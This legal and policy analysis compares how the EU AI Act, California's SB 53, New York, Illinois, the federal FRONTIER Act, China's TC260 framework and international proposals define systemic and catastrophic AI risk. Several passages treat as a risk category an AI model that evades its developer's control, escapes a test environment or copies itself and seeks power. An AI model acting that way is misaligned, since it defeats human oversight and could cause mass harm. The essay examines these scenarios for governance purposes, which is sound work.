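- it grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it develops quickly
- its effects compound
- it is hard to reverse
- its impact is asymmetric, so that a few people or events can cause great harm

Suppose a company's chatbot gives women worse advice than men about negotiating a salary. Discrimination is a matter of fundamental rights, so it belongs on the initial list. But if the company found that its newest model was no more biased than older ones, it could argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities and take it off the list. It could not remove biological weapons this way. Hacker and colleagues call this the code's "fundamental rights gap". The gap reflects a compromise between negotiators who wanted the code to concentrate on extreme risks and others who wanted it to give equal attention to rights.

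The code doesn't set a harm threshold either. The text reproduced by *AI Act Documents* commits signatories to keeping systemic risks "acceptable". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, then keep risks below it. Two signatories could therefore choose different levels for the same danger. California's legislature, by contrast, set numerical harm thresholds.

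Companies that follow the code are not presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. In the omnibus's recitals, the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. This contradicts Hacker and colleagues, who write that signatories who follow the code benefit from that presumption. Providers may still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but a regulator can disagree. Formal EU technical standards would give stronger protection, but Schwab and colleagues found that none yet existed for general-purpose models.

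### A broader definition

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's definition is too narrow and that the older DSA identifies systemic risk better. They propose four criteria, drawn from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. These are the scale and scope of the damage, whether the harm is collective (society loses more than the sum of individual losses), whether it may be irreversible, and complexity, which makes harms cascade in ways that are hard to predict or contain.

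None of the criteria refers to how advanced a model is. The paper also distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

- **A single model.** Companies in hiring, lending and content moderation all rely on the same model, so one bias distorts decisions in all three.
- **Several models.** Financial firms use different models trained on similar data. In a market panic, the models all recommend selling at once.
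- **A model within a platform.** Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, generated sexual images of people without their consent, and users could spread them on the same network.
- **A model within an institution.** A police force uses software trained on past arrests to decide where to patrol, which entrenches the bias in its earlier decisions.

The AI Act's definition works best for harm that starts with one model and spreads through the products built on it. It is harder to apply to a market panic in which each firm's model might be unremarkable and behave as its developer intended, because the danger would come from the similarity between the models.

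The paper tests the DSA, the AI Act and its own criteria on three kinds of harm:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Covered by name | Probably covered | Systemic |
| Hallucinations | Covered on very large platforms and search engines | Doubtful | Systemic if widespread |
| Environmental damage | Arguably covered, through health and rights | Covered, in the authors' view | Systemic |

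Hacker and colleagues consider hallucinations a clear case of systemic risk that the AI Act's model rules struggle to cover. In one set of tests they cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and its successor, GPT-4, 29% of the time. If better models make fewer errors, hallucination is hardly a risk specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues suggest it might still qualify because better models may phrase their errors more convincingly, making people more likely to act on them, but they consider this argument a "narrow road".

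Scale still matters under the paper's criteria. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. The paper treats this as a serious harm to one person, but not a systemic one if such errors are rare. The harm would become systemic if false statements were common enough to make people lose trust in shared sources of information, including evidence used in court.

The evidence that larger models discriminate more is mixed. Some studies find less explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues therefore rely partly on the argument that companies use the most advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more, so their bias can affect more people. The market condition is easier to meet because a biased hiring tool keeps employers from finding the best workers.

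Their environmental argument is weaker. They argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, and that climate damage affects the market. But they don't explain how emissions would spread down the value chain, as the third condition in Article 3(65) requires. A company that adds a model to its accounting software also takes on any security flaw in the model, but not the emissions from training it.

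All three harms count as systemic under the four proposed criteria, and it is unclear what the criteria would exclude. They set no numerical thresholds, and the paper doesn't specify how many of them a risk must satisfy. A regulator could use them to explain why a harm is serious, but would find it harder to use them to tell a company that it has no duty.

### Does the AI Act contradict the financial meaning?

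The paper's most important criticism is that tying systemic risk to the most advanced models contradicts decades of research in finance, which found that the danger comes from how institutions interact and that the failure of a small local bank can start a cascade. By analogy, a modest AI model could pose a systemic risk if enough hospitals or power companies depended on it. The AI Act may overlook such a model and cover a far more powerful one that hardly anyone uses.

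This seems right as a point about meaning. Article 3(65) does not require any system to break down, so a lawyer who knew "systemic risk" only from banking would misread the AI Act. Other scholars cited in the paper argue that the label expresses precaution about powerful models rather than an identified threat to the stability of a particular system.

The best argument against extending the AI Act's duties more widely is that a legal duty needs somebody to perform it. When many similar models fail together, no single developer caused the failure or could have predicted it by testing its own model. A rule for the most advanced models gives the regulator a short list of companies with the money and staff to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote, in a statement reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, that the obligations apply to providers of the most advanced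 models on the EU market, such as OpenAI's o3.

Bank regulators also single out a short list of large banks for extra duties, but they choose those banks partly by how connected they are to other banks. The closest equivalent for AI would be to count the hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on a model.

Other rules cover some harms outside the narrow definition. Hacker and colleagues cite "nudification" apps, which use ordinary image models to make fake nude pictures of real people, as an example of severe harm from models far from the frontier. In the omnibus, the EU added these apps to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, so it did not need to change the definition of systemic risk. This approach works for harms that legislators can name in advance, but it is less useful against an unexpected chain of failures, the kind of event for which economists developed the concept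 of systemic risk.

The two sides are closer than the charge suggests, because Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may limit its duties to a few companies. They consider it legitimate to do so to spare small firms, give companies a clear rule or focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. Their main proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the criteria for which models carry duties because of it, which the AI Act combines. Those criteria could still include compute, test scores or company size. The change would mostly affect what the covered companies have to examine. OpenAI, for instance, would have to assess large-scale hallucination even if its newest model hallucinated less than older ones.

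Separating the definition of a risk from the judgment about which models matter would also make the EU's law easier to compare with others. A foreign regulator could then accept the EU's definition and still choose its own compute threshold. At present, adopting the definition means accepting that judgment too.

### One product under two definitions

The EU already has to reconcile its own two meanings of systemic risk. When a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large search engine, the DSA applies to the search engine and the AI Act to the model. Under a recital of the AI Act, discussed by Hacker and colleagues, regulators should presume that a company that manages its risks under the DSA has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

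The omnibus strengthened the DSA's role in overseeing AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for these systems, though the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

This resembles an equivalence clause between two laws of the same legislature, and it shows where such clauses can fail. An assessment under the DSA would examine false answers about elections, but it would be much less likely to examine whether the model could evade its developer's control, because loss of control is not on the DSA's list. The presumption depends on someone noticing that gap. Hacker and colleagues also want companies to assess the model and the platform together, since a recommendation algorithm can carry a model's biased answer to millions of people.

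### The convergence problem

Even a perfectly drafted definition would not solve what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the convergence problem. As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, different disciplines can identify and model the same systemic risk in incompatible but legitimate ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose one.

Suppose a regulator asks whether a chatbot threatens elections. A computer scientist asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about voting and finds that 3% of its answers are false. A social scientist surveys voters before and after they use it and finds no measurable change in their beliefs. A risk engineer concludes that the result could be severe if the chatbot gave voters the same wrong closing time for polling stations on election day. A lawyer asks whether any of this interferes with the right to vote. Each is assessing something different,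 so more data would not necessarily make them agree, even though none of them has made a mistake.

The problem complicates enforcement, because two companies could assess the same risk in good faith, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. A regulator who preferred the engineer's method would have trouble explaining why the social scientist's was wrong. The problem also limits what countries could gain by copying Article 3(65) word for word, since their regulators might still favour different disciplines. The code helps a little by specifying four risks that every signatory must examine.

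Hacker and colleagues cite work that contrasts the explicit mandates and sets of indicators used by financial authorities with the thinner guidance in the DSA and the AI Act. Economists still disagree about systemic risk, but financial supervisors can at least use the same figures for debts and losses when they debate it.

### How many jurisdictions require an assessment of systemic risk?

The mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues in August 2026 shows how widely the idea has spread. The sample includes the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and Peru, but not the United States or China. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills. They accepted only original texts, excluded defence and national security, and applied an eight-step test to determine whether each document dealt with general-purpose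 AI. This left 101 documents. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The researchers needed a definition of systemic risk assessment that would work across all twenty. They counted any provision that directs someone to assess the risks of general-purpose AI to a system, a sector or society, rather than the risks of one decision or to one person. The risk also had to be severe enough to disrupt a sector or to amount to what the OECD calls a serious AI hazard. The sector test is based on a banking definition from the Bank for International Settlements. The duty could fall on a developer, a company using AI or a public authority.

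Schwab and colleagues' definition of systemic risk is closer to the one used in finance than the AI Act's is. It does not require high-impact capabilities, and it includes a whole sector's dependence on a few model providers if that could cause serious economic damage. They deliberately set a lower threshold than the EU's because they had built their framework partly from EU law and did not want it to favour the EU.

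The number of jurisdictions with such a requirement depends on how strictly one uses the word "require":

| Test | Jurisdictions out of twenty |
|---|---|
| At least one provision on systemic risk assessment, including guidance and unpassed bills | 16 |
| At least one such provision in binding law | 4 (Australia, Brazil, the EU, South Korea) |
| A binding duty on AI providers across the whole economy | 2 (the EU, South Korea) |

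The idea is further from universal than it appears in the first row, which includes Chile and Nigeria, where there are only bills. Australia's binding rules apply to suppliers of internet services, and Brazil's apply to courts that use AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither country's binding rules cover model developers. The sample also counts France and Germany separately from the EU, whose law binds both, so the results are not twenty independent decisions.

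Public authorities must carry out the assessment under 46% of the provisions, but none of these provisions requires them to examine a model specifically before its release. Fewer than a quarter of all the provisions require anyone to share the finished assessment with a named authority. Most assessments would therefore stay with the organisation that wrote them, and governments could not compare the findings even if they agreed on a definition.

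The EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions with binding duties on providers, also require them to assess different dangers. Schwab and colleagues found that five of the eleven provisions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks were in EU documents. South Korea's act refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but names none of the catastrophic risks. A Korean developer could apparently complete its legally required assessment without considering biological weapons, which the EU's code requires every signatory to examine.

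## How American law defines catastrophic risk

The American definition of catastrophic risk combines a harm threshold with a list of risk pathways. California enacted it in SB 53 in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted it almost unchanged, and a bill in Congress contains a modified version.

### California's definition, phrase by phrase

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

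- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anyone gets hurt. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes negligible ones, but SB 53 attaches no probability to either word. One company might consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mass poisoning material while another dismissed it. The law leaves much of this judgment to the companies. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that large developers must publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the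 law does not explicitly require any specific test.

The definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if the company never releases it. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from a poorly guarded server and used the model to make a nerve agent, the company's storage of the model could have contributed to any resulting deaths. The model also need not be the main cause, since a terrorist group's money and its own chemist could also contribute materially to the same deaths.

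Whether the cyberattack route applies depends on whether a person supervises the model. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step as it writes malicious software, and the software does $2 billion of damage to hospital computers, the route probably doesn't apply because the gang supervised the model. If an AI agent plans and carries out the same attack by itself, the route does apply, even though the damage is the same. Evading control is a broader route because it requires no crime. A model that escaped its operator's control and accidentally overloaded a power grid could meet the definition.

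SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from three sources. The first is information a model outputs that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model's recitation of a page from a chemistry textbook would be excluded, but weeks of help correcting a user's failed experiments probably would not. The other two are lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

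In the definition, the words "arising from a single incident" directly follow "property", with no comma, so a lawyer could argue that they limit only property damage. More than 50 deaths would then count even if they involved none of the listed routes. That would make little sense, because the list begins with weapons designed to kill people, so a court would probably apply the words to both kinds of harm.

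### Harm and pathway together

A risk meets the statutory definition only if it involves both the harm threshold and a listed pathway. A model's escape from a test environment therefore counts only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the escape will cause harm above the threshold. The models in the Hugging Face break-in appear to have taken a listed pathway, but that alone would not satisfy the definition. Some summaries obscure this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts the casualty and damage figures in the same bulleted list as the three pathways, with "or" before the last item, which implies that any one of them is enough. On that reading, every model that escaped a test environment would pose a catastrophic risk.

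Other summaries depart from the statute in smaller ways. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, joins the figures for deaths and damage with "and", although either is enough, and omits serious injuries. Gluck's table describes the second route as unsupervised conduct that would "constitute a crime", whereas the statute names only four crimes. The table also gives the threshold as "50+" people, which would include exactly 50, but the statute requires more than 50. Anyone preparing a crosswalk from such summaries could mistake a difference between summaries for a difference between laws.

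### How New York and Illinois came to use California's text

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The act used a different term, "critical harm", and set a threshold of 100 deaths. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with agreed amendments that replaced this definition with California's.

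The change broadened New York's definition. It lowered the threshold to just over 50 people, removed the "probable consequence" test and, according to CSIS, added evading control to the listed routes. But it also made the consequences of meeting the definition lighter. The original act would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final version relies on publication and reporting. Companies may have found the broader definition easier to accept because it no longer determined whether they could deploy a model.

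Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has the same thresholds and also covers AI evading control. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as "substantially identical". According to a CSIS analysis finished in June 2026, a Massachusetts bill had the same thresholds, and a Michigan bill still used the older figure of 100 deaths.

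### The federal drafts

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. According to Bullock, some of its transparency provisions came "almost verbatim" from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched those in the state laws but left out their "single incident" requirement.

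Without those words, harm from separate events could count together. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent ran an online scam that took $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, for a total of $1.2 billion. A developer in California could argue that each theft was a separate incident, so none came close to the threshold. The draft's wording would have made that argument much harder. But a rule that adds up separate events needs a limit on time or cause. Otherwise a popular model could eventually reach 50 serious injuries through unrelated assaults years apart, which few people would call a catastrophe.

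Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the same broader project. The bill's text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), restores "single incident". It also puts a comma before "arising", which supports applying the "arising" phrase to deaths and injuries as well as property damage.

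The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the weapons route, so the model that the gang directed to write malicious software could now meet the definition. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so fairly basic help could count if people could not get it elsewhere.

The new wording may also let a developer argue that help with a weapon is publicly available because a rival's free chatbot already gives the same help. California's law prevents this argument for information by requiring the public source to be something other than a foundation model. The FRONTIER Act keeps that requirement for information but does not repeat it in its weapons route. A court might apply the requirement there too, but the bill would be clearer if it included the requirement in both places.

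### Weighing a model's benefits against its risks

California's definition mostly determines what companies must assess and publish. The FRONTIER Act would also use its definition to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would apply this test to the largest developers.

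The bill gives no formula, but a simple version of the test would compare two expected values:

Σ (probability of each benefit × its value) > Σ (probability of each catastrophe × its cost)

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the auditor values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion, so a 1% chance of it has an expected cost of $10 billion. The model would pass easily because its benefits far outweigh that risk, and the test as written would not require a further $100 million safeguard that could halve the risk. The test would also allow more risk from a model with larger benefits.

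There is a reasonable argument for such a test. A rule that considered only risk would need another way to decide how much risk to tolerate, and might block a model that could save many lives. Drug regulators also weigh benefits when they approve medicines with dangerous side effects. But patients usually get a medicine's benefits as well as its risks, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model.

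The test also counts benefits and harms differently. The bill sets no minimum size for benefits, so saving each of a billion users one minute could count as a benefit. But the test includes only risks that meet the definition of catastrophic risk, so a series of smaller attacks might not count. The bill leaves open whose benefits count and how to compare lives with money. Applicants for an auditor's licence would have to propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would decide whether those methods were adequate.

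An auditor would have some reason to be cautious. It could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The definition would also limit a new federal power to suspend or restrict models. The Secretary of Commerce could use this power on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding.

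The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This is awkward because a risk can be present long before the event itself. If a model had a small but material chance of enabling an attack five years from now, that risk would be present today, and under a literal reading the Secretary could suspend the model immediately. Under the ordinary meaning of "imminent", the Secretary could do so only if the attack itself were close.

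The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after July 23, when the House referred the bill to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on September 16, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date and said a vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). The bill appears to have gone no further by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

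### Three cases

The definitions differ by only a few words, but those words can decide whether a risk counts. Suppose a developer can foresee each of the following events and has to decide whether the risk is catastrophic:

| | California, New York and Illinois | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemical attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty linked attacks kill five people each | Only if they are a single incident | Probably | Only if they are a single incident |
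| AI trading failures destroy $5 billion of share value | No | Probably not | No |

Suppose a group relies on a model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a train station and kills 60 people. The attack passes the harm threshold, happens in a single incident and follows a listed route. The risk is therefore catastrophic under every version of the definition, provided that it was foreseeable and material and that the model's help was not already available elsewhere. Sixty deaths would not have been enough under New York's original threshold of 100.

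If the group had instead asked the model when the station would be busiest and then attacked with rifles, the same number of deaths would not qualify in any of the three states. Rifles are not on the list of weapons, and people, not the model, carried out the shooting.

**Twenty linked attacks.** The same group releases small amounts of the nerve agent in twenty cities over a month, killing five people each time. The attacks kill 100 people in total, but no single attack comes near the threshold. SB 53's definitions do not specify when several events count as one incident.

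A prosecutor could point out that the statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model" that provides assistance. If the model explained in one conversation how to make the nerve agent, that conversation might be the single incident from which all 100 deaths arose. This argument would be weaker if twenty separate cells had each asked the model for help. The developer would reply that "incident" ordinarily means an attack, with its own place and victims.

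Insurance disputes show how uncertain it can be whether several attacks count as one event. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed over whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different conclusions for different groups of insurers, whose policies varied in wording. The crashes were 17 minutes apart and part of one plan, so twenty attacks over a month would be even harder to treat as one.

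The June draft would have made the question less important by removing "single incident". Under the FRONTIER Act the question matters again, with greater consequences, because the answer could determine whether the Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model.

**Correlated trading failures.** Several investment firms use AI models that react to the same false signal and sell the same shares, which lose $5 billion in value. This is the closest of the three cases to what an economist would call systemic risk, but it falls outside the American definition of catastrophic risk for more than one reason.

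SB 53 includes "intangible property", which would normally cover shares, but Gluck notes that under a separate provision a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion in its definition of property. Even if the firms had lost $5 billion in cash, the harm would have to come about in one of the listed ways. Selling shares because of a mistaken forecast is not a cyberattack or a theft, and the models have not evaded anyone's control. It might also be hard to show that any one developer's model had materially contributed to the loss.

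The equity exclusion matters more when a model does take a listed route. Suppose an unsupervised agent hacks a software company, which spends $200 million on repairs while its shares lose $3 billion in value. Only the repairs would count, leaving the attack far below the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion prevents investor panic from causing a moderate attack to be classified as catastrophic, but it also means that pension savers could lose billions from an attack that falls outside the definition.

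### Why the rules agree on method but not on scope

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI. Six were US state bills: the California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan measures, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators.

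All nine frameworks required developers to have a safety framework, assess their models' risks, take measures to reduce those risks and publish the safety framework, though developers could leave out sensitive details. Nearly all also required developers to secure their models against theft or unauthorised access.

The frameworks applied these steps to different companies and models, and defined the dangers differently. All the state bills included weapons of mass destruction, and serious crimes or cyberattacks by models with little human control. Most also included loss of control. Only the EU's code included wider harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A company could therefore follow the same procedure in California and the EU but investigate more risks in the EU.

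CSIS argues that the frameworks developed together between 2023 and 2025, and that they agree more because many of the same people and companies helped shape them than because other governments copied the EU. For instance, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote a report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on most of the proposals.

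This is a plausible explanation for the shared procedures, but the evidence shows only that the same people were involved, not which provisions they influenced. The nine frameworks are also not independent, since six are American state bills and several of those changed to match SB 53.

The EU and the American states disagree about which harms count. Existing law may explain this better than the choice of experts, since the same experts worked on both sets of rules. The AI Act's broader definition of systemic risk was already law when experts wrote the EU's code, but American legislators had no such definition to follow.

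The wording itself is stronger evidence of the agreement between American states. New York replaced its own definition with California's, and the FRONTIER Act repeats much of the same text. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect" because, once California had passed a less controversial version, other legislatures could adopt its text without repeating the same negotiations. They also adopted its gaps, including the undefined term "single incident".

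## Whether governments already share a list of extreme risks

American states agree on what counts as a catastrophic risk largely because they copied one another's laws. The Strategic Foresight Group (SFG), a think tank in Mumbai, argues that governments with very different political systems, including those of the United States and China, are coming to worry about the same few extreme risks. If they also defined those risks the same way, much of the work of writing a shared legal definition would already be done.

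### The claim and its evidence

SFG launched its report in Geneva on July 6, 2026. A press notice, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), names eight jurisdictions that SFG considers to be adopting complementary approaches: the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. SFG identifies four risks that recur among them:

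- offensive cyber capabilities, including the danger of AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and support decisions about a response
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

Strategic Foresight Group (SFG) reviewed existing policies and consulted experts in several regions, according to GCSP's launch announcement, *The Essential Convergence* (2026). While studying governments, SFG was also trying to bring them together. Its *Existential Risks* (2026) describes a process, run since January 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, for "developing convergence" among countries with substantial AI capabilities. This dual role is a reason to check the examples, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

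SFG's standard of evidence is loose. ICT4Peace reports that the four categories have begun to appear "across policy frameworks and scientific warnings worldwide", but a country's scientists may warn of a risk that doesn't worry their government.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article first published by Forbes, gives the fullest list of examples, but several are weaker than they look. The evidence for the UAE is a framework written by G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. Part of the evidence for China comes from a research laboratory. The article lists Brazil among the countries that have passed laws, although only its Senate has approved the AI bill. South Korea has a law, but Schwab and colleagues found that it names none of the catastrophic risks. None of the federal American examples binds developers. They are the discussion draft of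 the Great American AI Act, a June executive order that directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models before release, and the Treasury Secretary's statement in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. The EU and a few American states are the clearest cases of binding law that names these risks.

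SFG wants governments to agree on shared definitions of extreme risks, among other things, which implies that they haven't yet done so. SFG concludes in its report that AI safety governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar", according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026).

The proposed agreement, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, would have five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses of AI
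- a protocol with common standards for identifying frontier risks
- an exchange for incident reports, including near misses
- an international insurance facility
- a "two-key" rule, under which both the developer and an independent body must approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models

The accord would cover only AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could cause irreversible loss of human control. It would cover cyberattacks only if they led to one of those outcomes, and it would not cover mass manipulation, which is one of SFG's four shared risks.

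Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) also has an annex of risk calculations. The report's stated aim, in a passage Founding Fuel quotes, is to find out whether developers can show that "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate". Epidemiologists similarly expect an outbreak to die out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. They can test this by counting infections, but it is less clear what a regulator would count for an AI model.

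### The AIR taxonomy

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (2024), by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, was an earlier attempt at a common list, and a much longer one. It compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies, and sorted the risks listed in them into 314 specific categories. The resulting AIR taxonomy has four levels. The top level covers system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

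How much governments agree in such a taxonomy depends on the level compared. Two governments might both have rules on "societal risks", but one might be concerned about election fraud and the other about criticism of its leaders. Their rules would match at the top level but have nothing in common at the bottom. SFG's four categories are narrower than AIR's top headings, but they raise the same difficulty.

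The AIR taxonomy is useful for writing tests, because a researcher can check whether a model refuses requests in each of its 314 categories. It was not designed as a legal definition. It records which risks policies mention, but does not specify how much harm would trigger a legal duty.

### China's official framework

The most important Chinese text on extreme risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on September 15, 2025. It comes from the national computer emergency response centre and TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework is official but not binding. The regulator calls it a "technical document" in its own announcement, translated in Geopolitechs'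 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The framework covers nearly thirty risks in three groups: flaws in the technology, risks from its applications, and wider effects on society, such as falling demand for labour. Two of its warnings closely resemble Western ones. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage on extremists and terrorists who could use AI to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 proposes keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training.

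TC260 also does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, with the risk of it "vying with humanity for control". It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260 also introduced a five-level scale for grading risks, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a compute figure for this scale, although GCSP reports that TC260 has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

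TC260's finished standards have a different emphasis. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but companies have strong reasons to follow it because China's binding rules require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. The binding rules are mostly about content. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI regulation.

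China therefore agrees with Western governments on weapons and loss of control mainly in its guidance, while its binding rules concentrate on a subject where they disagree. This could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out its first framework only four months after releasing the framework.

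### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have a separate voluntary framework that, unlike TC260's, sets thresholds. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed only basic testing for models below it and stricter checks for models above it.

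The first results appeared in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory tested models in seven areas and put each in a green, yellow or red zone. A model in the green zone could go into routine use, one in the yellow zone needed stronger safeguards, and developers would have to suspend development or deployment of one in the red zone. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks.

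Those results are from July 2025, and later models are far more capable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update from February, also added 17 harder test scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks, so yellow ratings from different years may not mean the same thing.

Version 2.0 of the framework has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These match SFG's four risks almost exactly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same lines for models whose parameters anyone can download. It assesses a risk by where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could withstand the harm. It calls for a wider safety margin for downloadable models because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

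### What happened to the promise of thresholds

The international wording began with the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The declaration therefore covered all four of SFG's subjects, but it did not define "catastrophic" and created no legal duties.

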